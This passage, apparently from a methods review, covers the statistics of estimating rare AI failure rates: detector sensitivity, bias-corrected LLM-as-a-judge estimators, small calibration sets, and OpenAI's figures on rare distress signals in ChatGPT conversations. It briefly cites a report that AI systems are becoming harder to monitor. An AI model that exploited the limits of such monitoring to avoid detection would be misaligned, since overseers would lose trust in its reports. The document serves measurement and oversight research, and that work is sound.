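Estimating sensitivity requires known failures, which are scarce when failures are rare. If a detector flags all of 20 known failures, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 86%. If it flags all of 100, the bound is 97%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tried to collect 100 verified violations by reviewing up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, but had difficulty finding that many, and its sensitivity estimates had wide intervals. Known failures may also be easier to detect than unknown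 ones, especially if a similar detector found them.

The detector's sensitivity can also change with the model being observed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Correcting the scores of language-model judges

Several recent studies correct for a judge's errors when estimating benchmark accuracy or how often people prefer one model to another. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combine the Rogan-Gladen estimate with an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, using 1,000 test answers, 200 human-labelled answers and 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%. Over 10,000 repetitions, the uncorrected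 95% intervals had almost zero coverage at most accuracies, while the corrected intervals had coverage close to 95%.

They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' replies. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons, coverage was 95% to 99% across six models.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen estimate with prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference measures the average difference between the judge's labels and human labels on a random sample of outputs, then subtracts it from the judge's overall score. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get.

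In simulations with 2,000 outputs and true rates from 10% to 90%, all the corrected methods had coverage of about 90%, as intended, or higher. On Chatbot Arena data, the uncorrected intervals' coverage fell to 0% for some pairs of models. PPI++ intervals had nearly 90% coverage and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while Rogan-Gladen intervals had 100% coverage but were 76 to 96 points wide.

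These results don't carry over to rare failures. In the main example, a random sample of 200 outputs has about an 80% chance of containing neither a flag nor a failure. Prediction-powered inference would then make no correction and estimate p as the flag rate, which is eleven times the true rate, with a narrow interval. PPI++ would give the judge's labels no weight and estimate p as zero, with an interval of zero width, like the Wald interval.

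The interval of Lee and colleagues is wide instead. Suppose people have labelled 100 failures and 100 non-failures, and the judge flags 90 failures and no non-failures. If the judge then flags 1,090 of a million outputs, the interval for p runs from 0 to about 1.1%. The simple limit q/s, which counts every flag as a failure, is 0.12%.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed labelling budget. Their rule uses the flag rate in place of p, which works when the two are close. In the main example, the rule gives about 90 labelled non-failures for each labelled failure, but minimising the variance with the true p gives about 1,000.

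Their correction remains valid when people deliberately collect many failures for calibration, making failures more common in the labelled data than in real use, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased under this shift unless the analysis corrects for how people chose the labelled outputs.

A detector's error rates may also differ between the models it assesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate was that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

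Fiedler recommends checking s − f for each model and comparing it between models. This check isn't sensitive enough for rare failures. If an update raises f from 0.0010 to 0.0011 because the new model writes in a different style, s − f hardly changes, but the corrected failure rate, calculated with the old f, rises from 1.0 to 2.1 per 10,000.

Typical calibration sets are far too small to detect such a change. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of similarity on 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 judged 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar, so the Clopper-Pearson interval for its false-positive rate is roughly 0.7% to 9%. An interval this wide can be adequate when similar pairs are common, but it is too wide for estimating a failure rate near 1 in 10,000.

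### OpenAI's estimates of rare conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for events about this rare. The events are signs of distress in users rather than model failures, but the measurement problem is the same.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
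| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs, while the one for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI described these figures as initial estimates that "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed. It said small differences in measurement could significantly affect such low numbers. It also said that detecting a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false positives, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. But it gave no intervals, sensitivity or false-positive rate, and didn't say whether it had corrected the estimates for detection errors.

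Sampling error is probably a minor problem at ChatGPT's scale. Ten million messages with a flag rate of 0.01% would contain 1,000 flags, enough to measure that rate to within about 6% if messages were independent. Detection errors could matter much more. If 0.01% is an uncorrected flag rate, the true rate would be 0.006% for a detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000, and 0.02% for one with a sensitivity of 0.5 and no false positives.

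False positives also accumulate when a study counts users rather than messages. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the detector wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000, it would wrongly count about 0.02% of users who send 20 messages a week. That is more than a quarter of the 0.07% reported for psychosis or mania. The detector would wrongly count fewer users if its false flags clustered in a few people's conversations.

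Human reviewers also make mistakes. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies in difficult mental-health conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Ordinary conversations should be easier to judge, but even a small error rate matters in a two-stage design. If reviewers wrongly call 1 in 1,000 acceptable outputs a failure, a sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs will produce about ten false failures. That would add 10 per 10,000 to the estimated failure rate, which is ten times the true rate in the main example. A second reviewer can check each apparent failure with little extra work, but this helps less if both reviewers tend to misjudge the same outputs.
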